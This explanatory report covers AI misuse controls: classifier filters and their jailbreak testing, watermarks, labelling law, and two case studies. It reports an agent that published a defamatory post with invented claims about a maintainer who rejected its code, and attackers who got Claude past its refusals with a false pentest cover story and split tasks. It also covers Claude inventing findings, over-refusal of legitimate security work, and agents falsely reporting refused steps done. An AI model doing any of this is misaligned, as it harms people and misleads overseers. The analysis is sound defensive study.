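Ending the rewards probably discouraged some people who wanted easy money, but AI tools were improving at the same time, so the two effects can't be separated in curl's case. Curl's experience is still a strong reason not to judge work by whether AI helped to write it, because a successful ban on AI-assisted reports would have kept out reports of many genuine flaws that people found that spring. Better filters also can't solve a shortage of maintainers when the reports are good.

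### Wrongful removals and laxer sites

Maintainers often have to act on suspicion. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, they marked 117 pull requests as slop only because the work looked AI-generated, and gave no reason for another 439. Contributors objected to about 4% of the decisions. This figure doesn't measure how often maintainers were wrong, because a beginner whose first contribution is rejected within hours may leave without objecting. A short explanation and a way to resubmit would make mistaken rejections less harmful, though providing them would take some of the time that the rules are meant to save.

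Appeals can also threaten a user's anonymity. In 2020 GitHub removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading online videos, after the US recording industry alleged that it broke copyright law. GitHub restored it after public protests and legal advice, and set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest similar takedown demands. But a developer who formally contests a takedown under US copyright law must give a name, and may fear a lawsuit. A strict identity rule for agents could deter whistleblowers in the same way. For ordinary posts, a platform could respond to spam by first limiting posting volume, and ask for a name only if that failed.

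Platforms also have commercial reasons to be lenient. heise online's *GitHub introduces measures against AI slop* notes that GitHub's owner, Microsoft, is one of the biggest promoters of AI, and criticises GitHub for not naming the problem clearly. Raskin and colleagues report that Codeberg, another code-hosting site, has changed its terms to ban contributions generated by language models. The ban protects Codeberg's maintainers but does little to reduce the total number of such contributions, because people can still submit them on GitHub.

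If a model repository refuses to moderate, Gorwa and Veale expect governments and campaigners to pressure the companies it depends on, such as payment firms, advertisers and internet infrastructure providers. The repository might then move to a part of the internet that people need special software to reach. That would deter many casual users, but not people who had already downloaded its models.

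## What can be done about the outputs themselves?

The company that runs a model can check text while the model is writing it, whereas a publishing platform can only check it once someone uploads it. The company can also add a mark that others can look for later. Checking text before delivery can prevent harm, while marks and rules that apply afterwards mostly help people recognise content, remove it or hold someone to account.

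### How a filter reads a request

A content filter is usually a classifier, a separate and often smaller model that scores how likely text is to be harmful. An input classifier scores the user's request, and an output classifier scores the answer. If the score exceeds a threshold, the service can refuse, stop the answer partway or send the request to a less capable model. A lower threshold stops more misuse but also blocks more legitimate work.

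The score depends on the text, and the text often doesn't show the purpose. In an account of Fable 5's security filters, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, which help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual use, such as penetration testing and writing exploits.
- Low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find.
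- Benign use, such as debugging and reading logs.

Anthropic acknowledges that only context separates a legitimate high-risk request from a harmful one. Its classifier can't check that context, so the company set it to block all high-risk requests. The clinic's test program would probably count as low-risk if it only checked for the flaw, but it would count as high-risk if it used the flaw to get into the server.

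The refusals that developers train into a model can also block defensive work. In the competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, where every request came from a defender, the models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the others. These words alone predicted refusals poorly, though, and a measure of the whole request's meaning predicted them much better. The models seem to refuse requests that resemble attacks, as defensive requests often do.

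### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The most detailed public tests of such filters concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a subject where few ordinary users need the blocked information. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe how Anthropic built them:

1. Researchers write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what the filter should allow and block. Explaining high-school chemistry is on the first list, and buying restricted chemicals is on the second.
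2. A model without the usual refusal training writes example requests and answers for both lists.
3. Software varies the examples, for instance by translating and rewording them.
4. The researchers train an input classifier and an output classifier on these examples, together with harmless material from contractors.

Without the list of allowed subjects, the filter would block too much ordinary chemistry. When a new threat appears, the researchers can change the list and generate new examples. The output classifier updates its score after every token, so the service can show an answer as the model writes it and still cut it off.

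Anthropic first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to get answers to ten forbidden questions, offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use.

The researchers then built a more practical version and tested it automatically. The classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing required by 23.7%. These figures don't describe the prototype that withstood the 3,000 hours of testing, so the first paper doesn't show that any one system was that robust with so little extra computing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants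 in a bug bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successors. The researchers first replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This cut successful attempts by more than half but needed 50% more computing. They then put a lightweight classifier in front of a more computationally demanding one, so that only suspicious exchanges reached the second. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google paper on similar filters, traces this idea to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a lightweight first step rejected most candidates.

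The final version first runs a probe, a small calculation on the numbers the model produces internally as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation because the model has already produced those numbers. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system then combines the probe's score with the classifier's.

| System | Added computing (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
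|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 28 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with probe | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The saving in cost is the clearest result. The final version adds about 1% to the cost of running a model, so developers have little financial reason to leave such a filter out.

The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system, which is correct if the baseline is the 0.38% from the first paper. But the table lists the previous generation at 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The 0.05% also includes refusals of harmful requests, so it isn't strictly a false positive rate.

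The robustness result rests on one serious weakness, which testers found in about 198,000 attempts over roughly 1,700 hours. A 95% interval for the true rate therefore extends to about 0.028 per thousand attempts, which is higher than the previous generation's measured rate. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final version. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

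A filter can still hinder attackers who get past it, because evading it can make the model much less capable. Some of the evasion techniques Anthropic studied lowered the model's score on graduate-level science questions from 74% to as little as 32%. Others lowered it less, and Anthropic expects attackers to look for those.

The errors of the probe and the external classifier were also more independent of each other than those of two external classifiers. This fits Yang's finding that a second check adds most when it works differently from the first.

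### False positives in security work

Refusal rates this low don't carry over to computer security, where defenders ask about attacks every day. When Fable 5 came out in June, Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that the service sent routine incident response and detection work to a weaker model, according to longform.social. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK said the same happened with terms as ordinary as "CVE", the standard label for a published flaw. The practitioner treated Anthropic's launch figure of 5% as a false positive rate, but the figure included every session in which the safeguards triggered, rightly or wrongly.

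Anthropic has loosened the filters since then. It said users of its coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the security filters with Fable 5.1, released in September. Part of the drop came from a policy change, because the company now lets the model search for flaws, which the filter used to block on purpose. That part would have occurred even if the classifier were no more accurate. The service still sends penetration testing and exploit writing to less capable Opus models. According to Anthropic's report on the model's safety tests, Fable 5.1's filters still trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

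Anthropic also started with broad biology filters and later narrowed them. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked so that people in other fields could use it sooner. By September, the filters triggered 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine.

Complaints from security work continued into November. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer describes asking Claude to look for easy security improvements in their own product. Claude found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. The engineer also wanted to know whether attackers could adapt published exploits against the product, which is much like what the clinic's maintainer needs to know.

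Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* that the engineer finished the analysis with GLM-5.3 on servers in the EU. Cornelißen points out that Anthropic's usage policy lets people test their own systems, and that a block doesn't by itself mean the user broke the rules. This is one person's account, and it doesn't name the Claude model involved. Still, the filter delayed a legitimate user without preventing any harm.

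False positives can do more damage when an agent makes the request. A person who gets a refusal can reword the question or look the answer up. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent responding to a break-in might skip the refused step and report the job as finished. An operator who relies on such an agent should therefore make it report refusals. Verified users can get looser filters, but they have to apply before the emergency.

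### Monitoring across many requests

A classifier that reads one exchange at a time can miss a plan spread over many. Monitoring over a longer period gives the company more evidence to judge by. For example, Irregular considers a request for advanced attack techniques more worrying when a new user makes it immediately than when it comes from someone with a long record of defensive work. Timing can also matter, because a working exploit for a flaw published yesterday is more dangerous than one for a flaw that most people patched years ago.

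This kind of monitoring needn't happen in real time, so the company can use slower and more expensive checks, including human reviewers. It can also correct earlier mistakes. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic says it keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days to catch misuse spread over several requests and to reduce false positives.

Anthropic had planned to limit the loss of privacy by monitoring records that stay in a customer's own storage. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that this system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, entered a public beta in November. By default, the customer's own staff do any human review. That should work well when one employee of an honest company misuses the model, but it would work badly if the company itself were misusing it, because the reviewers would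 work for the people they were meant to catch.

Even a good monitor covers only one service, and a patient attacker can build up a harmless history before misusing it. Monitoring also tends to detect misuse only after the model has answered some of the requests, so it more often limits harm than prevents it.

### Statistical watermarks

A filter can't affect text once it has left the service, but a watermark can help people recognise it later. A language model often has several suitable options for the next token, and software can choose among them to leave a pattern that readers don't notice.

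Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published one well-known method in 2023. Before each token, the software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into favoured and other tokens. It then makes the favoured ones slightly more likely. Anyone with the key can repeat the division and count how many favoured tokens a text contains. The test is:

z = (g − pT) / √(Tp(1 − p))

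Here T is the number of tokens, p is the share of favoured tokens expected in unmarked text, and g is the number of favoured tokens found. The numerator is the surplus of favoured tokens over the number expected by chance, and the denominator is how much that number typically varies by chance.

If half the vocabulary is favoured at each token, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens would contain about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. If the test finds 130, z is 4.2, and fewer than one unmarked passage in 50,000 would score that high by chance. If it finds 108, z is only 1.1, and about one unmarked passage in seven would score at least that high, so the result is inconclusive.

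A watermark is usually harder to detect in code than in prose because a programmer has less freedom in choosing words. After the first half of a command, only one ending may work. Suppose the watermark raises the share of favoured tokens to 65% wherever the model has a free choice. If every token in a 200-token passage of prose allows a choice, about 130 will be favoured. If only 53 tokens in a 200-token program allow a choice, about 34 of those will be favoured, along with about half of the other 147 by chance, for a total of about 108. At that rate the program would need to be about 2,800 tokens long to reach a detection score of 4.2, and most small scripts are much shorter.

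Anthropic began watermarking Claude's text in August 2026 with a related method from Google DeepMind called SynthID-Text. *How Claude's text watermark works* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that this method doesn't favour any words. A model normally uses a random number to choose between suitable words, and the watermark instead derives that number from the key and the last few words. Anthropic compares this to playing a board game with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are as varied as before, but someone who knows about pi can recognise the game afterwards. The detector therefore uses a different calculation from the one above, but it also works better on long texts with many free choices. Anthropic confirms that code generally carries less of the watermark, though comments inside the code can carry more.

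Watermarking doesn't seem to make text worse for readers. When Google DeepMind gave some Gemini users watermarked answers, their ratings had no statistically significant difference from ratings of unwatermarked answers. The watermark contains nothing about the user, which protects privacy but means it can't help investigators identify who generated a text.

Anthropic's watermark detector can only estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved in writing a text. It can't check for other companies' models, because those companies use their own keys. The watermark usually survives light editing, but a complete rewrite removes it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 marked models, but on six older ones the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings for how randomly the model picks words. Someone who runs a downloaded model controls the software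 that picks the words, so they can leave out such a watermark.

For now, only certain organisations, including regulators, news media, fact-checkers and researchers, can use Anthropic's text detector. The gardener who finds a false claim on the garden-tool company's blog would have to ask one of them to run the text through the detector.

### Signed files, stored outputs and detectors

Images and other files can carry a different kind of provenance mark. When Claude makes a PNG or JPEG, it attaches a Content Credential, a signed note in the file's metadata that follows an open standard called C2PA. Anyone can read the note with free software, and the signature makes it hard to forge. The signature can show whether someone has changed the file since, according to PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products*. But a screenshot or a conversion to another format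 can remove the note. A valid signature is therefore good evidence that Claude processed the file, but a missing one is almost no evidence that Claude didn't.

Platforms can use such marks to label content automatically. PPC Land reports that YouTube reads Content Credentials and Google's watermarks, and labels a video as AI-made even if the uploader didn't declare it. This helps most when uploaders forget to declare AI use or don't bother.

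A developer could also keep a copy of everything its model writes and search the copies when someone submits a suspicious text. This works on code, which can carry only a weak watermark, and the search can compare meaning as well as exact words. Krishna and colleagues reported in 2023 that such a search recognised 80–97% of reworded texts while wrongly matching 1% of human-written ones. But the developer must store its users' outputs for as long as it wants to recognise them, and customers who pay for a service that keeps no data would object. Short matches in code are also unreliable, because two people can get the same few standard lines without either copying the other.

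AI-text detectors work without the developer's cooperation. They look for features more common in AI writing, such as certain words and sentence patterns. Early ones were poor. OpenAI withdrew its own in 2023, after reporting that it caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. The same year, Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers.

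The best detectors have improved greatly since then. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago tested three commercial products in 2025 and found the best one, Pangram, had error rates close to zero, even on short passages. Their results don't apply to every detector, and models have changed since the test. Even a very accurate detector would wrongly flag some people if a platform ran it on millions of posts, so a positive result justifies a closer look but not an automatic ban.

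### Checking code whoever wrote it

Even if all these methods worked perfectly on code, a maintainer who receives a pull request would know that an AI model wrote it, but not whether it contains a security flaw. Knowing the origin can help a project enforce its disclosure rules or decide which contributions to review first. But it can't replace checking the code, and the same mistake does as much damage whether a person or a model makes it.

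Several kinds of check work on any code:

- Static analysis reads the program without running it and looks for known dangerous patterns.
- Dependency scanning compares the program's components with lists of published flaws.
- Tests run the program and compare the results with what it should do.
- Fuzzing feeds it large amounts of unexpected input to see whether it fails.

AI models now do some of this work too, including in Anthropic's Claude Security, but curl's experience shows why a person should review their reports.

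An operator can require an agent's code to pass tests before release. It is better if someone other than the agent writes the tests, because an agent that misunderstands the task may make the same mistake in both the code and the tests, and the faulty code will pass.

For this purpose, scanning is much more useful than marking. But it mainly protects the people who run the code and those who depend on them, not the people an attack program is used against. A scan of the clinic's test program could show that it only tests for the flaw, but not whether the next user will run it on their own server or a stranger's. A well-tested exploit is also more dangerous than one full of mistakes, so potential victims still depend on repairs to their own systems.

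### The European and Chinese labelling rules

Until recently, marking AI content was mostly voluntary. The European Union and China now require it, although they divide the work differently.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Users of these systems must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

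A voluntary code explains how companies can comply. It has two halves, one for providers and one for those who publish the content (European Commission, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026) reports that companies that sign the first half also promise to offer a way of detecting their marks. About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, had signed by August. Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide because it doesn't yet have a lasting way to limit it to Europe.

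For the garden-tool company's blog, the duty to label depends heavily on the deployment settings. A post about pruning roses probably isn't a matter of public interest, but one about the safety of a common pesticide might be, and the company would then have to label it if the agent published it on its own. The Act exempts text that has undergone human review or editorial control if a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. If an employee properly reviewed the post before publication and the company took that responsibility, readers would see no label. The text could still carry the model's watermark because, as The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* points out, a machine-readable mark is not the same as an on-screen notice.

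China's rules, which have applied since 1 September 2025, also require both kinds of mark but give platforms a larger role. A platform must check the metadata of uploaded files for hidden marks and tell readers when it finds one. If there is no mark but the uploader declares that AI made the content, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform finds other signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated content.

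| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for machine-readable marks from older systems | 1 September 2025 |
| Hidden mark | The provider adds it | The provider adds it to the file's metadata |
| Visible label | Whoever uses the system labels deepfakes and some public-interest text | The provider labels many kinds of output; uploaders must declare AI content |
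| Platform's part | No general duty to look for marks under Article 50 | Must check metadata and label posts |

The Chinese approach deals with a gap in the European one, where a provider can mark a file correctly and no platform reads the mark. It also gives platforms more power over what readers believe about a post, and a "suspected" label may harm an honest writer who cannot easily prove authorship. Both systems depend mostly on providers obeying the law, so they do little about fake reviews written with a downloaded model.

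### What a label leaves open

An accurate AI label may still give readers little help in deciding whether to trust a post, because both AI models and people can write accurate or inaccurate posts. Once readers are used to seeing labels, they may also trust unlabelled text more than they should. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* warns against reading too much into the presence or absence of a watermark. Someone who used Claude to improve the phrasing of their own work can end up with the same watermark as someone who had it write everything, and text without a watermark may still come from an AI model.

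A label also doesn't show whether a post does harm. If the garden-tool company's blog falsely accuses the gardener of selling diseased plants, a notice that AI wrote the post won't bring back the lost customers. Defamation law deals with the false statement and the damage to the gardener's reputation, whether or not AI wrote it. Similarly, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned fake reviews since October 2024, including those written by AI, because they deceive customers about who has used a product. Removing such a review protects all readers, including those an AI label might not warn.

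A fake nude picture of a real woman harms her even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake, so the remedy has to be removal or prevention. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including those made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The EU has intervened earlier in the Misuse Chain. According to FEDIL, the July amendment to the AI Act bans AI systems designed to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent, with a transition period that ended on 2 December.

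Rules about harm usually take effect after publication, and a victim needs time, money and an identifiable person or company to complain about. A watermark may help an investigator trace which company's model was involved, but it can't identify the account, the operator or the employee who should have read the post. Anthropic also states that its watermark doesn't change who is legally responsible for a text. To establish responsibility, someone would need the operator's logs or the platform's account records, and then a rule about who had a duty to act.

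## Which controls would have stopped two real cases?

Two incidents are publicly documented in enough detail to assess how controls at each of the four places might have worked. In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code. Five months earlier, Anthropic had caught a group using its coding tool to break into organisations in several countries. Nobody can rerun either event with different controls, so all statements below about what a control would have done are judgements.

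### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. On 10 February an agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to make part of it faster. The agent's blog post *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026) describes a typical beginner's mistake. A script replaced one function in all 52 places where it appeared, and the project's automatic tests failed almost at once. The agent then limited the change to three safe places and measured a 36% gain in speed.

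Shambaugh closed the request. Matplotlib requires every contribution to involve a person who understands the code, and Shambaugh had written up this task so that a newcomer could learn from it. The agent's log, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), records that the agent then looked up Shambaugh's past contributions, wrote a post accusing him of hypocrisy, uploaded it to a website hosted by GitHub, and linked to it from the closed request. The post was about 1,100 words long and blamed the rejection on prejudice and insecurity. According to Shambaugh's website, The Shamblog, the post also presented invented details as fact.

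The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for running agents on one's own computer. Its operator came forward anonymously six days later, in a statement reproduced on The Shamblog. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, and to set up a website and blog often about the work. The operator supervised it through replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent passed on complaints about the post, the operator replied, "you should act more professional".

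The operator also switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent did. The agent ran in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but did not protect other people.

A settings file described the agent's personality in plain English. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not stand down. Shambaugh found no sign of a conventional jailbreak in the file. The file also included the instruction "Don't be an asshole", under the heading "The Only Real Rule", but this did not prevent the agent's behaviour.

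GitHub's records show that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack eight hours in, according to The Shamblog. It also published an apology during those 59 hours, but the attack stayed online. The operator left the agent running for six days after the attack and didn't explain why.

The Shamblog reports that about a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to the agent's blog. Ars Technica, a respected technology news site, then covered the story with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. It withdrew the article, but only after publishing this second set of false statements.

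### Who decided to attack?

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted autonomously, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was posing as an agent. These are the estimates of one well-informed person who was also the target.

He cites the unbroken activity, research and writing too fast for a person, and a clear difference in style between the agent's posts and the operator's as evidence that the agent acted autonomously. He can't tell whether the operator or the agent made the settings file combative, since OpenClaw lets agents edit these files. The operator didn't know when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared.

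The operator could send messages throughout the 59 hours and had reasons to play down their own part, which is evidence against the agent having acted autonomously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the conditional apology, which begins "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you". On the possibility that a person posed as an agent, Shambaugh mentions an early Tsinghua University estimate that people pretending to be bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for agents.

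The 59 hours of activity are good evidence that software was running, but weak evidence about who chose the target. One short message from the operator could have started the attack without leaving a trace on GitHub. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well start such an attack by itself, but pointed out that an operator could just as easily prompt it to. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* found much of the coverage too credulous.

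Better evidence may never appear because the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, according to Slashdot. Outsiders therefore can't check the history of the settings file, the operator's messages, or which model wrote the post. The operator's identity is also unverified. No one seems to know how common such attacks have become. In November, Matias (2026) was still asking on social media whether anybody was collecting examples of agents used for harassment.

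### The espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins and attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. China's foreign ministry replied that the country doesn't support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

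Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to exploit the weaknesses Claude had found. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. The attackers mostly used ordinary open-source security-testing tools, which they had connected to Claude.

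Claude's training should have led it to refuse, but the attackers said they worked for a legitimate security firm testing defences, and split the operation into tasks that each looked harmless. Truthful claims of permission hadn't helped the students in Campbell and colleagues' study, so an unchecked claim seems a poor way to tell attackers from defenders.

The attackers exposed themselves by working so long and so intensively. At the peak they sent thousands of requests, often several a second. (Anthropic first announced thousands per second, but corrected this the next day.) Over the following ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing systems to detect such campaigns earlier.

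heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* relays the outcome as an attack that was ultimately prevented, but "interrupted" would be more accurate. The attackers had already taken a large amount of private data, and the evidence suggested that they had passed their access to other teams. Closing a Claude account doesn't remove an intruder from somebody else's network.

### What the critics disputed

Several security specialists doubted that the campaign was as autonomous as Anthropic said. Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt". Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get these models to do things that nobody else could, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*. Others said agents couldn't yet carry out long sequences of steps without human help and were little better at automating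 attacks than hacking tools that had existed for decades.

The objection about long sequences may have been fair in autumn 2025, but AISI's later tests on simulated networks undermine it. Anthropic's own report partly answers Tentler's objection by describing a much less obedient and reliable tool than the headline figure suggests. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It produced login details that didn't work and presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results.

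The complaint about missing evidence is stronger. Kevin Beaumont, another security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that let other organisations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who called the report "90% Flex 10% Value". It also reports that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator that people who wanted "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established companies, were manipulating him. Anthropic says it shared information with affected organisations and the authorities. That may have helped them, but the public can't use it to check the 80–90% figure.

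The choice of control doesn't depend much on the exact percentage of the work that Claude did, which is disputed. If Claude had done only half, the attackers would still have needed accounts, given a false reason for their requests and sent many requests.

### The four places compared

The table applies each kind of control to both cases. The last column is a judgement, which for the matplotlib case is based on the explanation Shambaugh considers most likely, that the agent acted without being told to.

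| Control and case | Step where it applies | What it needed to know | Legitimate uses hit | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access, matplotlib | The operator signs up with each provider | That a hobby coding project would end in a personal attack | Almost everyone who writes or codes with a model | No effect |
| Access, espionage | The attackers open accounts or ask for security work | Whether the security firm and its clients' permission were real | Lone testers and small firms | A serious obstacle, if filters also restrict unverified users |
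| Deployment, matplotlib | Just before the agent uploads the post | That the post attacked a named person | Routine posts, which would wait for a reader | Prevention, if the operator read the post |
| Deployment, espionage | Set-up, and each approval | Nothing that the attackers didn't know already | Firms that run many agents, if the developer lowers its rate limits | None from the attackers' settings; some delay from rate limits |
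| Hosting, matplotlib | Upload, and again after a complaint | That the claims were false, and who ran the agent | Helpful bots and anonymous critics | A shorter period online |
| Hosting, espionage | Download of the testing tools | What each person would do with them | Defenders who use the same tools | Very little |
| Outputs, matplotlib | While the model writes the post | Whether the claims about a real person were true | Complaints, reviews and journalism | Uncertain |
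| Outputs, espionage | Each exchange, and the pattern across many | How the separate tasks fitted together | Authorised security tests | Weak for single exchanges; monitoring did interrupt the campaign |

### Stopping the post

The least disruptive change would probably have been to keep the agent's blog private. The operator said the blog was a way to see what the agent was doing without getting messages about it, and a page that only the operator could open would have done that just as well. The post about the failed tests would have been there too, though other programmers couldn't have learned from it. The agent could still have put its accusations in a comment on matplotlib's own page, but the project's maintainers can hide comments there, while Shambaugh couldn't hide posts on the agent's website.

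If the operator wanted a public blog, the obvious alternative was to require approval before posting. The 1,100-word post takes about five minutes to read, and a reader could have noticed without checking any facts that a report on a bug fix had turned into an attack on somebody's character. But approval helps only if the operator didn't want the attack. By Shambaugh's odds, it had at most a 75% chance of preventing the post. This operator had also told the agent to stop asking for guidance. If there is an even chance that such a person would approve a post unread, the figure falls to about 38%.

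Limiting what the agent's login allowed could have helped without anyone having to read what the agent wrote. The agent used one GitHub account and one command-line tool to submit code, comment and publish its website, so while it was trusted to propose bug fixes, it could also publish whatever it wrote about the people who rejected them. Separating these permissions would have hindered agents that legitimately maintain a project's website, but this agent's main job was to fix code.

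Controls on access would have come too early. When the operator signed up, the project was a hobbyist's attempt to improve scientific software, and there is no reason to think an identity check would have turned the operator away. The check might have helped after the attack by giving a provider somebody to contact. But Shambaugh didn't know which providers were involved, and if one had closed the account, the operator could have continued with the others.

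Matplotlib's rule kept the agent's code out of the library, but it didn't apply to the agent's website. GitHub, which hosted both, would have had difficulty acting in time. Activity around the clock is a good sign of automation, but the agent's post appeared in the eighth hour of activity, when the account could still have belonged to a person working a long day. People were already reading the attack by the time the pattern was unmistakable.

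GitHub could have taken the post down within minutes of a complaint, but Shambaugh asked it not to delete the account because he wanted a public record of what had happened. Hiding a disputed post while keeping a copy would respect both interests better than deletion. A registered contact for the operator would have saved Shambaugh from appealing to strangers for help, but it might not have shortened the six days much, because the operator already knew about the complaints and could have stopped the agent.

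The effect of an output filter is the hardest to judge. Shambaugh says that ChatGPT and Claude refuse to write such a post when people ask on their websites. But an agent whose code has just been rejected might send the model what looks like a request for help with a complaint about unfair treatment. A filter strict enough to catch this would block many honest complaints about maintainers, and perhaps Shambaugh's own posts about the agent. To check the post's claims, a filter would have needed facts about his motives that no filter has. An AI label would have added nothing, because the post was openly written from the point of view of an AI agent, and many readers agreed with it anyway.

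### Stopping the break-ins

The espionage campaign already had human approval at its most important steps, but the attackers were the ones giving it. They reviewed Claude's findings, authorised the attacks and decided what data to keep. Better logs or narrower permissions would have made the operation more orderly without stopping it. An effective control had to belong to somebody the attackers couldn't overrule, which meant Anthropic or the organisations under attack.

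Anthropic's Logan Graham told members of the US House that the attackers had neither hacked the company nor compromised the model's internal code, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. The attackers used accounts, so the account is a sensible place for a check. Their cover story was also easy to test with the kind of evidence Anthropic now requests in its verification programme.

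Such a check would probably have slowed the attackers and might have exposed them, but a state can set up a real company or steal the account of a firm that has already passed. The check also achieves nothing unless classifiers block security work for everyone who hasn't passed it. That burdens legitimate users such as lone penetration testers, who have fewer ways around the block than a state does.

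A classifier that checked one exchange at a time would have had little to flag, since each task looked like a normal part of a security test. A strict one could have blocked all work on exploits, but that would have blocked honest testers too. Monitoring over a longer period showed a pattern that wasn't visible in single requests, and it is the only control in either case that demonstrably worked, though late. Anthropic could lower the threshold to detect such activity sooner, but it would then probably flag more security firms that test several clients' systems at once, because their activity looks much like this group's to the developer.

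Rate limits might have made the attack slower or more conspicuous. Sending two requests a second would have required three accounts at the lowest-tier limit Ansari reported, 50 requests a minute. Needing three accounts is a small obstacle for a government, but a software company running dozens of coding agents would run into a low limit every day.

Hosting platforms could have done the least. They distribute the testing tools that the attackers used, but defenders use the same tools and copies are widely available. The targets were better placed, since their own controls would have worked whichever model the attackers used. Anthropic confirmed break-ins at only a handful of the 30 or so organisations. Its report doesn't say whether good defences, Claude's mistakes or the account bans protected the rest, so we can't credit monitoring with saving all of them.

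The bans didn't end misuse of Claude either. Malpedia, a research index of malicious software, tags Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report with 37 of the company's labels for groups that misuse Claude.

### If the circumstances had been different

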